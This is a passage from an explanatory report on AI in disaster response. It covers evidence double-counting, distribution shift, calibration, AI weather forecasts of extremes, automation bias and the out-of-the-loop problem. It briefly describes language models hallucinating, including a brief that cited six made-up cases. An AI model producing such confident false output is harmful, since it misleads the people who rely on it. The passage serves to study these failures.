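The base rate also depends on conditions that night. If the river is a metre or so below the top of the levee and there is a wet patch at its foot, an engineer might put the chance of failure at 1 in 20 before any alarm. An alarm from the same detector would then mean a 71% chance of failure. But the 1 in 20 is a judgement, because the town hasn't had enough similar nights to calculate a failure rate. For a wholly new kind of event, even an expert may have little to base such a judgement on.

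### When a second source is an echo

A weak alarm can become strong evidence when a second detector confirms it. Suppose a second detector, equally accurate and independent of the first, also sounds. It would catch about 90 of the 95 real failures behind the first alarm and repeat only 2%, or about 40, of the 1,998 false alarms. The chance of failure is now 90 in 130, or about 69%.

Before any alarm, the odds that the levee is failing are 1 to 999. An alarm is 47.5 times as likely when the levee is failing as when it is safe (0.95 / 0.02), so each independent alarm multiplies the odds by 47.5. One alarm brings the odds to about 1 to 21, and two bring them to about 2.3 to 1.

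Now suppose the second source is a situation report that reads "possible levee failure at the north bend", written after its author saw the first detector's alarm. The report would contain the same sentence whether the alarm was true or false, so the chance of failure stays at 4.5%. Software that treats the report as independent of the alarm will display 69%.

Systems that merge text with sensor readings are especially prone to counting the same evidence more than once. For example, a duty officer copies a sensor alarm into a log, the police quote the log in a briefing, and a resident posts the briefing online. If the software treats just two of these texts as independent confirmation of the alarm, it will calculate a 99% chance of failure from a single reading. Removing duplicates may not help, because the time formula used to group reports gives two messages an hour apart a score of almost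 zero, so a late paraphrase would pass as a separate report.

Sources can also overlap in part. If heavy rain tends to set off both detectors, the second might repeat half of the first one's false alarms instead of 2%. The chance after two alarms would then be about 8%, far closer to the chance after one alarm than after two independent ones. To avoid double counting, the system has to record where each claim came from and count each origin once. A patrol that inspects the levee supplies new evidence, provided it reports what it saw and not what the control room told it to expect.

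### When the event differs from the training data

The Bayes' rule calculation assumed that the detector would perform tonight as it had in testing. It may not if the data it receives in use differ from the data it learned from, a problem called distribution shift.

Training records are short compared with the time between the rare events they need to cover. UChicago News' *AI is good at weather forecasting. Can it predict freak weather events?* notes that the usual weather data go back about 40 years, while experts considered Hurricane Harvey's floods in 2017 a once-in-2,000-year event. For any one place, an event that rare has about a 2% chance of appearing in a 40-year record.

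Conditions also change after the records end. SAPEA gives the example of wildfires breaking out further north as the climate warms. A new housing estate or a straightened channel can alter how a river responds to the same rain. Even the response to a crisis changes the data. Once residents have left a flooded district, emergency calls from it stop, and software that estimates severity from the number of calls may report that the flood is easing.

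A simple example shows how a model can be confident and wrong. Suppose a town's past floods all came from rainstorms, and the danger passed some hours after the rain stopped. A model trained on them might learn this rule, where h is the number of hours without rain:

P(danger has passed) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.5h))

After 4 dry hours the model's stated confidence is 88%, and after 12, the longest gap in its training data, it is 99.8%. When a warm spell melts snow in the mountains and the river rises after 48 dry hours, the stated confidence is more than 99.999%. It is highest for the case least like the training data because nothing in the formula measures how unfamiliar the input is. Real models have far more inputs, but many share this weakness.

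Hospitals faced this problem during the COVID-19 pandemic. Reviews in 2020 covered more than 700 AI models for the new disease. SAPEA reports that the vast majority of the models for reading chest scans had a high risk of bias, mainly because their datasets were small or unrepresentative and they had not been objectively validated. Sometimes the positive scans came from one setting and the negative scans from another. A model trained on such data can score well by recognising the setting, perhaps from the look of the images, and then fail on new patients.

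Software can at least check whether an input lies outside its training range. In the snowmelt flood, a rule that flagged any input of more than 12 dry hours would have been enough. The check is harder with hundreds of inputs, because each value may be ordinary while the combination is new. For example, the records may include heatwaves, blackouts and wildfire smoke, but never all three at once.

### Whether stated confidence can be believed

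Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and actual accuracy. If a system is well calibrated, the events it gives a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. To measure this, evaluators collect many past predictions, group them by stated confidence and count how often each group was right. The invented figures below are for a tool that predicts whether a street will flood, with 100 predictions behind each percentage:

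| Stated confidence | Right in familiar floods | Right in a new kind of flood |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 61% | 52% |
| 80% | 79% | 60% |
| 95% | 94% | 70% |

The average gap between the tool's stated and actual accuracy is 1 percentage point in familiar floods and about 18 in the new kind, where the gap is widest when the tool is most confident. SAPEA says some current AI systems also tend to be overconfident when the data have shifted.

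Correcting the stated figures, for example by displaying 60% whenever the tool produces 80%, requires outcomes from the new kind of flood, which nobody has while the first one is happening. A correction based on ordinary cases can also go wrong at the extremes. In the study by Wessel and colleagues, record heat occurred 1.48 times as often as the physics ensemble had forecast before correction, and 0.72 times as often after a correction fitted to two earlier years, so forecasts that had been too low became too high. The better of the AI ensembles had a ratio of 0.97, close to the ideal of 1.

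Even a ratio of 1 can hide errors that cancel out, such as too many warnings in one region and too few in another. Good calibration is also not enough by itself, because a good forecast has to separate dangerous nights from safe ones. In the earlier example, a levee detector that reported a 0.1% chance of failure at every check would be perfectly calibrated but useless.

Frequent forecasts make calibration easy to check. The National Hurricane Center's forecasters estimate how likely a patch of disturbed weather is to become a tropical cyclone, and they made 664 such forecasts for the Atlantic in 2025. Cangialosi and colleagues found that the two-day probabilities generally matched what happened, but that when the seven-day outlooks gave a 10% to 30% chance, storms formed more often than forecast. An emergency manager may have ten comparable cases at most. Over ten cases, a tool with a true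 accuracy of 70% has about a 15% chance of being right at least nine times, which would make a stated confidence of 90% look justified. Even when a confidence score is trustworthy, users have to act on it, and whether they do depends on how the system presents it and how they have trained.

### New situations and local context

SAPEA concluded in an assessment published on 11 December 2025 that AI is not yet equipped for new situations without training data, or for interpreting contexts that vary widely. It found that AI excels at standardised tasks with plenty of data, such as monitoring rivers, assessing damage from satellite images and sorting social media posts in floods, wildfires and droughts.

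SAPEA uses "context" to mean local knowledge, culture, politics and the relationships between organisations. Much of this is never recorded in a database. A neighbour may know which residents on a street will refuse to leave without their animals, and a mayor may know that two agencies stopped cooperating after the last flood. Official documents are of limited help. SAPEA cites research that describes humanitarian situation reports as "fundamentally confused".

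SAPEA's statements about language models may be out of date, because its example of a large model was GPT-4, which is several generations behind the models of late 2026. SAPEA reported that the models of the time were prone to hallucinations (plausible but false statements) and that their answers lacked variety, a drawback when a leader needs to consider unlikely scenarios. It also cited research from 2024 on detecting disinformation, in which language models handled new material better than older text classifiers did but still lost accuracy on unforeseen events.

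SAPEA's claims about AI reasoning have become outdated faster than its other claims. It wrote that AI still can't reframe a problem when the first approach fails, citing a 1995 work on how people make sense of events but no test of a current model. Language models have become much better at working through unfamiliar problems since SAPEA wrote this, so the claim is a poor guide to what they can do now. But general ability doesn't establish that a model's confidence matches its accuracy in a crisis. Evaluators would have to measure that on crisis questions.

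The point about context has held up better, because it concerns missing information more than ability. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, for instance, access to the database made language models accurate about fire records. A stronger model can make better use of a patrol's report on the wet patch, but only if someone has entered the report.

### Record heat and grey swans

Meteorologists have tested the claim that AI fails on unprecedented events more thoroughly than anyone else, and their results have changed quickly. Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that three AI models underestimated how often temperature and wind records would be broken and by how much, and that the errors grew with the margin by which the records were broken. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond the record* that this doesn't show that AI models can't forecast new extremes, because the three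 models each gave a single forecast and were trained to minimise squared error.

Suppose tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 38°C or 42°C, and the local record is 41°C. A model trained to minimize expected squared error will forecast the average, 40°C, so it will not forecast a record that has a 50% chance of happening. An ensemble can show the danger, with half of its runs at 42°C.

When researchers tested AI ensembles, the ranking for heat reversed, with the AI ensembles doing better than the physics ensemble. Wessel and colleagues examined cases in 2022 when the temperature exceeded the 1979–2017 record for that place, month and hour. Measured against ECMWF's gridded estimates of the weather, between 39% and 45% of these records were hotter than every run in the physics ensemble, so its forecasts in effect put their probability at zero. For the two AI ensembles, the share was 9% to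 21%. Measured against thermometers at 5,778 weather stations, the physics ensemble missed 62% to 63% of records entirely and the AI ensembles 50% to 52%, so even the AI ensembles gave no warning of about half the records.

Van Velthoven and colleagues examined forecasts of temperatures well beyond the old records and found that four AI ensembles mostly kept their lead for heat and cold. Results for wind were mixed. At the most extreme heat threshold only 28 cases remained, some of them probably from the same heatwave. For one leading AI ensemble, about 99% of the gain on record heat in forecasts two days ahead came from cases in which no record fell, which means it was better mainly at avoiding false alarms.

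Whether that counts as better depends on what the forecast is for. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, compared single forecasts and found that the AI models' errors were mostly missed extremes, while the physics model's were mostly false alarms. The physics model scores better when only the extremes that happened are counted, and AI models generally score better when false alarms are also penalised. An emergency manager can tolerate far more false alarms when deciding whether to open a cooling centre than when deciding whether to move care-home patients.

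Grey swans, events that are possible but so rare that the training data contain none, are a harder test. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues removed all tropical cyclones of Categories 3 to 5 from a model's training data and then tested it on storms of Category 5, the strongest class. The model could not forecast them accurately. It showed promise when strong storms were missing from only one region, because it could apply what it had learned from strong storms elsewhere.

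This result makes the word "unprecedented" less clear-cut. A flood may be new to the river town but similar to floods on many other rivers, so a model trained on all of them has some relevant examples to draw on. The model has no such examples for a kind of levee failure that nobody has recorded anywhere.

Researchers are also trying to create the missing examples. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) used a weather model to simulate Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. They made small changes to the starting conditions until the simulated storm turned towards the US East Coast, as Hurricane Sandy had in 2012. The simulated storm was more intense than Sandy, with a central pressure more than 20 hectopascals lower. They suggest using such storms as training data and in emergency planning. A planning exercise needs only a plausible storm, but a forecasting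 model trained on many simulated storms would also learn any errors in the weather model that produced them.

### Combining AI with physical models

SAPEA recommends building physical knowledge into AI models and running them alongside traditional ones. Physical laws still hold in a record-breaking flood. However unusual the rain, a model that has to conserve water cannot predict that half of a river's flow will disappear between two gauges, as a purely statistical model might.

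The National Hurricane Center already uses both AI and physics models. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* (2026), Hogsett explains that the two make different types of errors, which helps forecasters judge the range of possible outcomes. AI models gave valuable early guidance on the track and strength of Hurricane Melissa in 2025, but traditional models did better on other storms. Local 10 reports that the best guide to hurricane strength in the 2026 season, up to early September, was a method that combines several models and corrects their known biases.

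Agreement between an AI model and a physics-based model is stronger evidence than agreement between two AI models trained on the same records, because the first pair is less likely to share the same errors. But the two are not fully independent, since most AI weather models still start from an estimate of current conditions produced by a physics-based system. In the river town, an AI forecast and a hydraulic simulation could both predict that the water will reach the top of the levee at three, and both be wrong because they took their starting level from the jammed gauge.

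## Why people accept wrong advice from a machine

Suppose the river town's gauge has jammed and the software recommends waiting because its reading is below the true water level. Calls from residents and the bridge camera both indicate higher water. Even a careful, competent manager might follow the software's advice. Researchers have proposed several causes for such mistakes. Each predicts mistakes in somewhat different circumstances, so experiments can help distinguish between them.

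### Five proposed causes

The simplest explanation is that people want to save effort. The psychologist Linda Skitka told Aviation Today (2000) that people like short cuts, and a computer that is usually right offers a very good one. If this is the cause, people should check less as checking gets harder. A manager can compare a gauge reading with a bridge camera in ten seconds, but checking a flood simulation might take an engineer all night. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, reports that users do defer to software more when its output is harder to verify.

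Limited attention differs from saving effort because it affects even a manager who means to check everything. If attention is the problem, people should make more mistakes when they have more tasks or less time, and they should sometimes look straight at contrary evidence without taking it in. A manager who sends buses down a flooded road may never have opened the patrol's report, may have opened it and dismissed it, or may have read every word without registering what it meant. Saving effort explains the unopened report well, but it doesn't explain why a manager would read the whole report and miss its meaning. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, suggest that when a task demands more thought than people can give it, they may accept a language model's answer without verifying it.

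People also tend to obey authorities, and they may treat a computer as one, especially if they believe it is smarter than they are. If so, they would defer to a machine more than to a colleague who gives the same advice. Ibrahim and colleagues add that language models write in a fluent, confident style, often with citations, so their text resembles an expert's even when it is false. In one American court case, lawyers filed a brief that cited six cases that a language model had made up.

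Another proposed cause is shared responsibility. People generally put less effort into a job when others share it. For example, each person claps less loudly in a group than alone. If people treat a machine as a teammate, they may monitor a situation less carefully when the machine is also monitoring it, even when they know it misses things. If so, adding a second officer to the control room would help less than expected.

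The last cause is learned trust. After a winter of accurate readings, the duty officer has good evidence that the gauge works, so some trust is reasonable. It becomes a problem when the officer extends it to conditions that the record doesn't cover. If this explanation is right, people should make few mistakes at first and more after a long run of correct outputs, then start checking again once the machine has visibly failed.

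### The flight simulator experiments

Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the founding experiment in 1999 as *Does automation bias decision-making?* Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. Whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point, they had to press the correct button. Half of the students also had an automated aid that displayed a message when one of these events occurred and told them which button to press.

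*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes how the researchers deliberately made the aid fail in 12 of 100 events. It gave no message for six and the wrong instruction for the other six. The researchers had told the students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were always right, so a student who noticed a disagreement knew which source to follow.

| | With the aid | Without the aid |
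|---|---|---|
| Missed events for which the aid gave no message | 2.44 of 6 (41%) | 0.18 of 6 (3%) |
| Wrong instructions followed | 3.92 of 6 (65%) | None to follow |

Almost a quarter of the students who used the aid followed all six wrong instructions, and only one followed none. The aid still raised the total number of correct responses because it helped with the other 88 events.

The omission result is stronger than the commission result because both groups faced the same six events. Students without the aid caught nearly all of them, so the events were not hard to see. The commission result has no such comparison because students without the aid received no instructions from it. Aviation Today reports an experiment by other researchers that partly provides one. In that experiment, 75% of crews with automatic sensing equipment shut down an engine, compared with 25% of crews with paper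 checklists.

The students relied on the aid even though they underrated it. They estimated that it gave a message for about 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%, so misplaced faith does not easily explain their reliance. Ibrahim and colleagues define overreliance by what people do, regardless of how they feel about the machine. This distinction matters because an emergency manager who sincerely claims not to trust the flood software may still act on it.

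The experiment gives only mixed support to the idea that people accept wrong advice to save effort. Students with the aid found the work as difficult as students without it and reported trying as hard. They also did no better with the joystick, so if the aid freed any of their attention, they didn't use it for steering. They may have saved effort without noticing, which a questionnaire can't show.

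Professional pilots made mistakes similar to those of the students, who were earning course credit and had little reason to care about an imaginary aircraft. In simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, the researchers triggered a false message of an engine fire. They had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators would confirm a real fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine, then wrote on a questionnaire that the message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire and that it would be safer to leave the engine running. Their decision is easier to defend than pressing the wrong button on a desktop simulator, because an engine fire is frightening and an airliner can fly with one engine off, but it was still a mistake by the standard they gave in the questionnaire.

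Mosier, Skitka and Heers studied pilots who flew aircraft with computerised cockpits. When the pilots explained their decisions afterwards, they tended to remember seeing cues that they had expected but that had never appeared. An emergency manager might likewise sincerely recall that the bridge camera footage had matched the gauge reading. An after-action report based on that memory would record a check that nobody made, and managers who later searched the archive would find that false record.

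The same study tested whether making pilots accountable for their performance would keep them alert, and found no significant effect. In an analysis the researchers ran afterwards, pilots who already felt accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. This doesn't establish that feeling accountable makes pilots careful, because careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable.

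Adding a second person didn't help either. Two people who each missed 41% of events independently would both miss the same event only about 17% of the time, but Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews were just as likely as people working alone to miss events the automation missed (omission errors) and to follow it when it was wrong (commission errors). Crew members may have felt less responsible because they shared the task, or they may both have been busy and looking at the same screen. Either way, two duty officers watching one flood display are not two independent checks. Training about automation bias reduced commission errors in this experiment but not omission errors, perhaps because a wrong instruction gives a person something to question.

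### Why a better machine can be harder to correct

Automation bias may not fade as software improves. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera. Across the experiments in that review, people made more automation bias errors with a machine whose accuracy was constantly high than with one whose accuracy varied.

The arithmetic is simple. Suppose that a check always reveals a wrong recommendation, and that the manager checks less as the software gets better. With invented figures for 1,000 recommendations:

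| Recommendations that are wrong | Recommendations that the manager checks | Wrong ones that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 10 |
| 20 | 20% | 16 |
| 5 | 5% | About 5 |

When the software improves from 100 mistakes to 20, the number that get past the manager rises from 10 to 16, because the share of recommendations the manager leaves unchecked rises from 10% to 80%. If the software makes only five mistakes, fewer get through than at the start, so the town is better off on average. But each mistake now has a 95% chance of getting past the manager, up from 10%, and a single mistake about the levee could outweigh the average improvement.

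Checking less can be reasonable. If a check takes three minutes, the manager needs about half an hour of checking to find one mistake in the worst software and ten hours to find one in the best, which is more time than anyone has on the night of a flood. Checking less does become complacency at some point, but it can be hard to say where.

The remaining mistakes may also be harder to notice. Engineers tend to find and fix the absurd ones first, such as an evacuation route through a lake, so the ones left look like good advice. Kahn and colleagues note that current AI errors are often plausible but false outputs rather than obvious breakdowns.

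A reliable machine also changes what a disagreement means. Suppose the software lists the riverside road as open and a patrol reports it under water. Let s be the share of cases in which the software is right about a road, and p the share for patrols. If their errors are independent and the road was as likely to be open as flooded beforehand, then

P(software is right | they disagree) = s(1 − p) / (s(1 − p) + (1 − s)p)

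If patrols are right 95% of the time and the software is right 90% of the time, the software has a 32% chance of being right when the two disagree, so the manager should believe the patrol. If the software improves to 99%, its chance rises to 84%. The manager then has good reason to think that the patrol has the wrong street, even though the patrol's report is the same.

A person who follows a machine against contrary evidence isn't always showing bias, because outside the laboratory that evidence is usually fallible too. The students in Skitka and Mosier's experiment didn't have this excuse, since they knew that their gauges were never wrong. But the calculation doesn't justify acting on the software without another look. A 16% chance that the road is flooded is more than enough reason to radio the patrol before sending buses down it.

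### Radiologists and physicians

Much of the recent evidence comes from medicine, partly because researchers can compare a doctor's answer with a known diagnosis. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested grade. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

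| Radiologists' experience | Correct grades | Correct grades when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists thought the suggestions came from a newly developed AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The experiment therefore shows how doctors respond to advice they believe comes from a machine, but not how often they go wrong with a real one. Almost a third of the later suggestions were wrong, far more than radiologists meet in practice, and no patient depended on the answers. The comparison was also with images that carried a correct suggestion, so some of the gap may be because correct suggestions helped.

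*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations lowered accuracy significantly below the baseline.

The radiologists may have accepted wrong suggestions because the first ten were correct and taught them to trust the machine. The study's design fits this explanation, but nobody can tell how much those ten suggestions contributed, because every radiologist saw them and there was no comparison group that saw a wrong suggestion from the start.

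Doctors also make omission errors with AI, missing problems that it fails to flag. Sánchez reports a study in which ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. When the AI had missed a cancer, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% unaided to 39% with AI support. The size of the drop is uncertain because the study was small and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors, but its direction matches the flight simulator results.

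People may accept wrong advice less often outside the laboratory. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study of electrocardiograms that software had wrongly labelled as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in a quarter of cases, a better record than the simulator students' 65%. In 10% of cases, patients were given unnecessary drugs for heart rhythm or clotting. However, few emergency managers can interpret a hydraulic simulation for themselves the way clinicians can read an electrocardiogram.

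In one experiment, researchers gave physicians the same incorrect advice and attributed it either to an AI system or to a human expert. According to Sánchez, the advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. People in doubt seem to rely on whatever advice they have, so a machine can mislead them even if they don't consider it more authoritative than a person.

### Wrong advice from a language model

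Flight-deck messages and suggested grades are terse, while a language model gives reasons for its answer. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of what happens when those reasons are wrong. The 44 participants were doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, a 2024 model. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

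Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in. They gave credit for the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps. Doctors who received unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those who received the planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The doctors' first choice of diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

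These averages cover all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the doctors did equally well on the other three, the effect of the errors on the flawed cases was about twice as large. Using the model was optional, and about 70% of the doctors consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician.

The trial shows that 20 hours of instruction and the freedom to ignore the model were not enough to protect doctors from flawed advice. The instruction may still have helped. As Sánchez points out, every doctor had received it, and untrained doctors might have done worse. The trial also had no group working without recommendations, so it can't show how much worse doctors did with the flawed advice than they would have done unaided.

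An emergency manager reading an AI briefing is in a similar position to these doctors. The briefing might recommend waiting an hour and give three plausible reasons, one of which rests on the superseded 2014 evacuation plan. To find the flaw, the manager has to redo much of the reasoning that the briefing was meant to spare them.

### How knowledge of AI affects reliance

Two related experiments used a military task that people can learn in minutes. Participants saw a picture of an aircraft and used the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail to judge whether it belonged to their own country or an adversary. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with only 10 or 7 seconds to look and with some features partly or wholly hidden. They gave an answer, usually received advice, and could then keep or change their answer. The researchers described the adviser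 as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was randomly right or wrong.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) studied automation bias in 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. It scored each person's background in AI by combining their knowledge, familiarity and experience. People with the least background had a 20% chance of changing their answer after advice from the AI. The figure rose to 25% for people with somewhat more background and fell to 16% for those with the most.

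Horowitz and Kahn explain the curve by the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of people who know a little about a subject to overestimate their understanding. Complete beginners are wary of AI, people who know a little trust it too readily, and people who know a lot have learned its limits. The pattern is plausible, and it appeared separately for knowledge, familiarity and experience. But the curve includes every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong, so experts who rarely change their answers may be ignoring good advice as well as bad. There is also little data at the top of the scale, since only 25 of the 9,000 got both quiz questions about AI fully right.

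The effect of labeling the adviser as a human or an AI depended on how its testing was described, which is less simple than a theory of machine authority would predict. When the description stressed extensive testing, people changed their answers most often for the human analyst, but when it said the adviser was still in testing, they changed them more often for the AI.

### The West Point cadets

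Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They thought that preparing for fast-moving battles might tempt cadets to delegate to machines, or that their training might make them more discerning.

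The researchers measured errors only in the easier rounds, where a careful person could verify the answer from the picture. In the table, "all rounds" apparently means all easier rounds with AI advice, and the middle row is a statistical estimate for rounds in which that advice was wrong.

| | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer, share of all rounds | 9.0% | 3.9% |
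| Switched to the AI's wrong answer, share of rounds with wrong advice | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not switch when the AI was right, share of all rounds | 45.1% | 44.4% |

On either measure, cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often. Even the middle row probably understates how much bad advice sways people, because someone whose first answer was wrong had no right answer to give up.

Kahn and colleagues call the bottom row algorithm aversion and conclude that people rejected right advice much more often than they followed wrong advice. That conclusion is doubtful. The AI was right in about half of the rounds, so 45% of all rounds is roughly nine in ten of the rounds with right advice, and people are unlikely to have rejected good advice that often. The count apparently includes everyone who kept their first answer, and many of those answers would already have agreed with the AI. Kahn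 and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

The gap between cadets and civilians in following wrong advice is better supported, but its cause is less clear. Kahn and colleagues favour education as the explanation. Cadets scored nearly twice as high as civilians on knowledge of AI. They also changed their answers almost twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for a less tested one, while civilians barely distinguished between the two. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference to the cadets.

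Yet the cadets were also much better at recognising aircraft. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the civilians got 52%, which is close to chance. People who are nearly guessing have good reason to take advice. The gap between the groups remained after the statistical model adjusted for practice scores, so skill at the task may not explain it. But background in AI didn't predict errors in that model, which counts against an explanation based on AI education.

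The groups also differed in other ways. The civilians came from nine countries and took the survey in 2022, before ChatGPT's release. The cadets were volunteers who earned a small course bonus, and fewer than half of those invited took part. In Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026), Horowitz said that the cadets' training is probably not representative of the military as a whole. The experiment tested only commission errors, because participants who received no advice had no chance to revise their answers.

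### When people reject the machine

A larger military study found aversion to AI advice, although many people had expected automation bias. Schneier (2026) describes the study, *Black Box Warfare*, in *AI for Military Support*. Researchers built a close replica of an AI system used to select military targets and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. They found strong evidence that participants resisted the AI's advice, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Adding explanations reduced this resistance.

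This contradicts the flight simulator results less than it seems to. The students pressed buttons to clear gauges, and their mistakes had no consequences. A person who accepts a targeting recommendation approves an action that may kill bystanders, and so has a reason to check it again. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people judge harmful inaction less severely than harmful action, even when the outcome is the same.

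If that carries over to floods, the danger may depend on what the software recommends. The police, the ambulance service and the mayor would scrutinize an order to move 4,000 people at night. Advice to wait another hour requires no one to act, so people could accept a wrong recommendation to wait more readily than a wrong recommendation to evacuate. No experiment described here has tested this, but it would be useful to do so.

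### Expertise, time pressure and stress

Experience with a task protects people to some extent. When the advice was wrong, the very experienced radiologists graded more than twice as many images correctly as the inexperienced ones, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI outputs more often. But even the best group of radiologists got fewer than half of those images right, and some research on pilots has found that the more experienced ones were more prone to omission errors. Experience teaches people how the task works, but years without incident may also lead them to trust the equipment.

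Experience with floods does not give someone knowledge of AI. A veteran emergency manager may recognise at once that the wet patch matters more than the gauge, yet not know that the search tool could return an outdated plan. A young analyst may have the opposite strengths.

Time pressure probably increases automation bias, though the direct evidence is weaker than people often suggest. In *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, van Zyl (2026) reports that reviews published in 2025 found more automation bias when people had to decide quickly, and that it affected highly experienced practitioners too. Horowitz and Kahn's participants changed their answers more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds combined shorter time limits with hidden features. A person who can't see the tail of an aircraft is right to give more weight to advice. To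 isolate the effect of time, researchers would have to vary the time limit while showing participants the same features.

Both the effort and the attention explanations predict such an effect. With only an hour to decide, even a careful manager will leave some recommendations unchecked. That may be the right choice if evacuating on unverified advice is safer than evacuating late. Accepting unchecked advice counts as automation bias only when a quick check was possible and worthwhile, such as a ten-second look at the bridge camera.

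Stress is harder to study, because an experimenter can't put anyone's life at risk. Two military disasters suggest that it doesn't consistently make people defer to the machine. In 2003, failures in the Patriot air-defence missile system's automated tracking and identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. In 1988, the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification and relied on their own mistaken judgement.

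In both cases people stuck to one interpretation of the situation when better evidence would have overturned it. That interpretation came from the machine in one case and from the crew in the other. This fits Endsley and Jones's observation that a wrong mental model is very hard to give up, and suggests that stress may strengthen whatever a person already believes. Two cases can't establish the effect of stress, especially since investigators chose them because they ended badly.

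Very little of this evidence comes from crisis professionals. The experiments described here tested students, pilots, doctors, members of the public, cadets and soldiers. None tested emergency managers deciding on an evacuation, and the Israeli personnel are the nearest equivalent. Pilots and radiologists also do their tasks far more often than emergency managers order evacuations. A radiologist who reads thousands of images may learn where the software goes wrong, but an emergency manager who might order two evacuations in a career has fewer chances to learn this.

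That difference could make learned trust more dangerous in a crisis than in a clinic. The duty officer sees the flood display every day, and almost always the river is low, the gauge is clean and the forecast is right. By the time the river reaches 5.8 metres, the display may have been right a thousand times, but nothing depended on it on nearly all of those occasions.

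## How people lose track of the situation while a machine monitors it

A manager who has received only correct advice all evening can still be unable to take over in time when the software stops. Suppose the flood display has been right about the river, the roads and the time left, but loses its network connection at 9.10. With one road blocked, the evacuation takes five and a half hours, so the order has to go out by 9.30. If the manager needs six minutes to notice that the figures have stopped changing, and another 15 to work out the situation from radio calls, the manager will not be ready to give the order until 9.31, a minute too late.

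This is the out-of-the-loop problem, in which people who supervise a task they no longer perform lose awareness and skill. The U.S. Air Force's *Autonomous Horizons* (2015), which Mica Endsley signed as the service's chief scientist, describes the same two delays, first in detecting a problem and then in diagnosing it. In the example, an alarm for the lost connection would remove most of the delay in detection but would not speed up diagnosis.

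Automation bias often accompanies the out-of-the-loop problem, but researchers test for the bias by giving people wrong advice and for the out-of-the-loop problem by taking the advice away.

### The ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge first described the problem in general terms in 1983, in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on industrial control rooms. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to a person. As the machine improves, that person steps in less often and gets less practice, but still has to handle the situations the designers couldn't. Bainbridge concluded that operators of a highly automated plant may need more training than people who run one by hand.

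Bainbridge also observed that operators who ran a process by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. Someone who takes over when software fails doesn't get that time.

A machine can also hide a growing problem by compensating for it. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) describes a Boeing 747 over the Pacific that was gradually losing power in one engine. The autopilot compensated with the rudder, so the pilot was unaware of the failure until the autopilot could no longer correct for it, and the aircraft fell thousands of feet before it recovered. Automatic pumps behind a levee could have a similar effect. If they run harder as more water seeps through, the street stays dry, and the manager learns how bad the seepage is only when the pumps reach their limit.

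### How awareness fades at each level

By nine o'clock, a language model might have condensed 60 situation reports into ten lines for the river town's control room. Even if every line is accurate, the manager can lose perception, comprehension and projection, the three levels of situation awareness.

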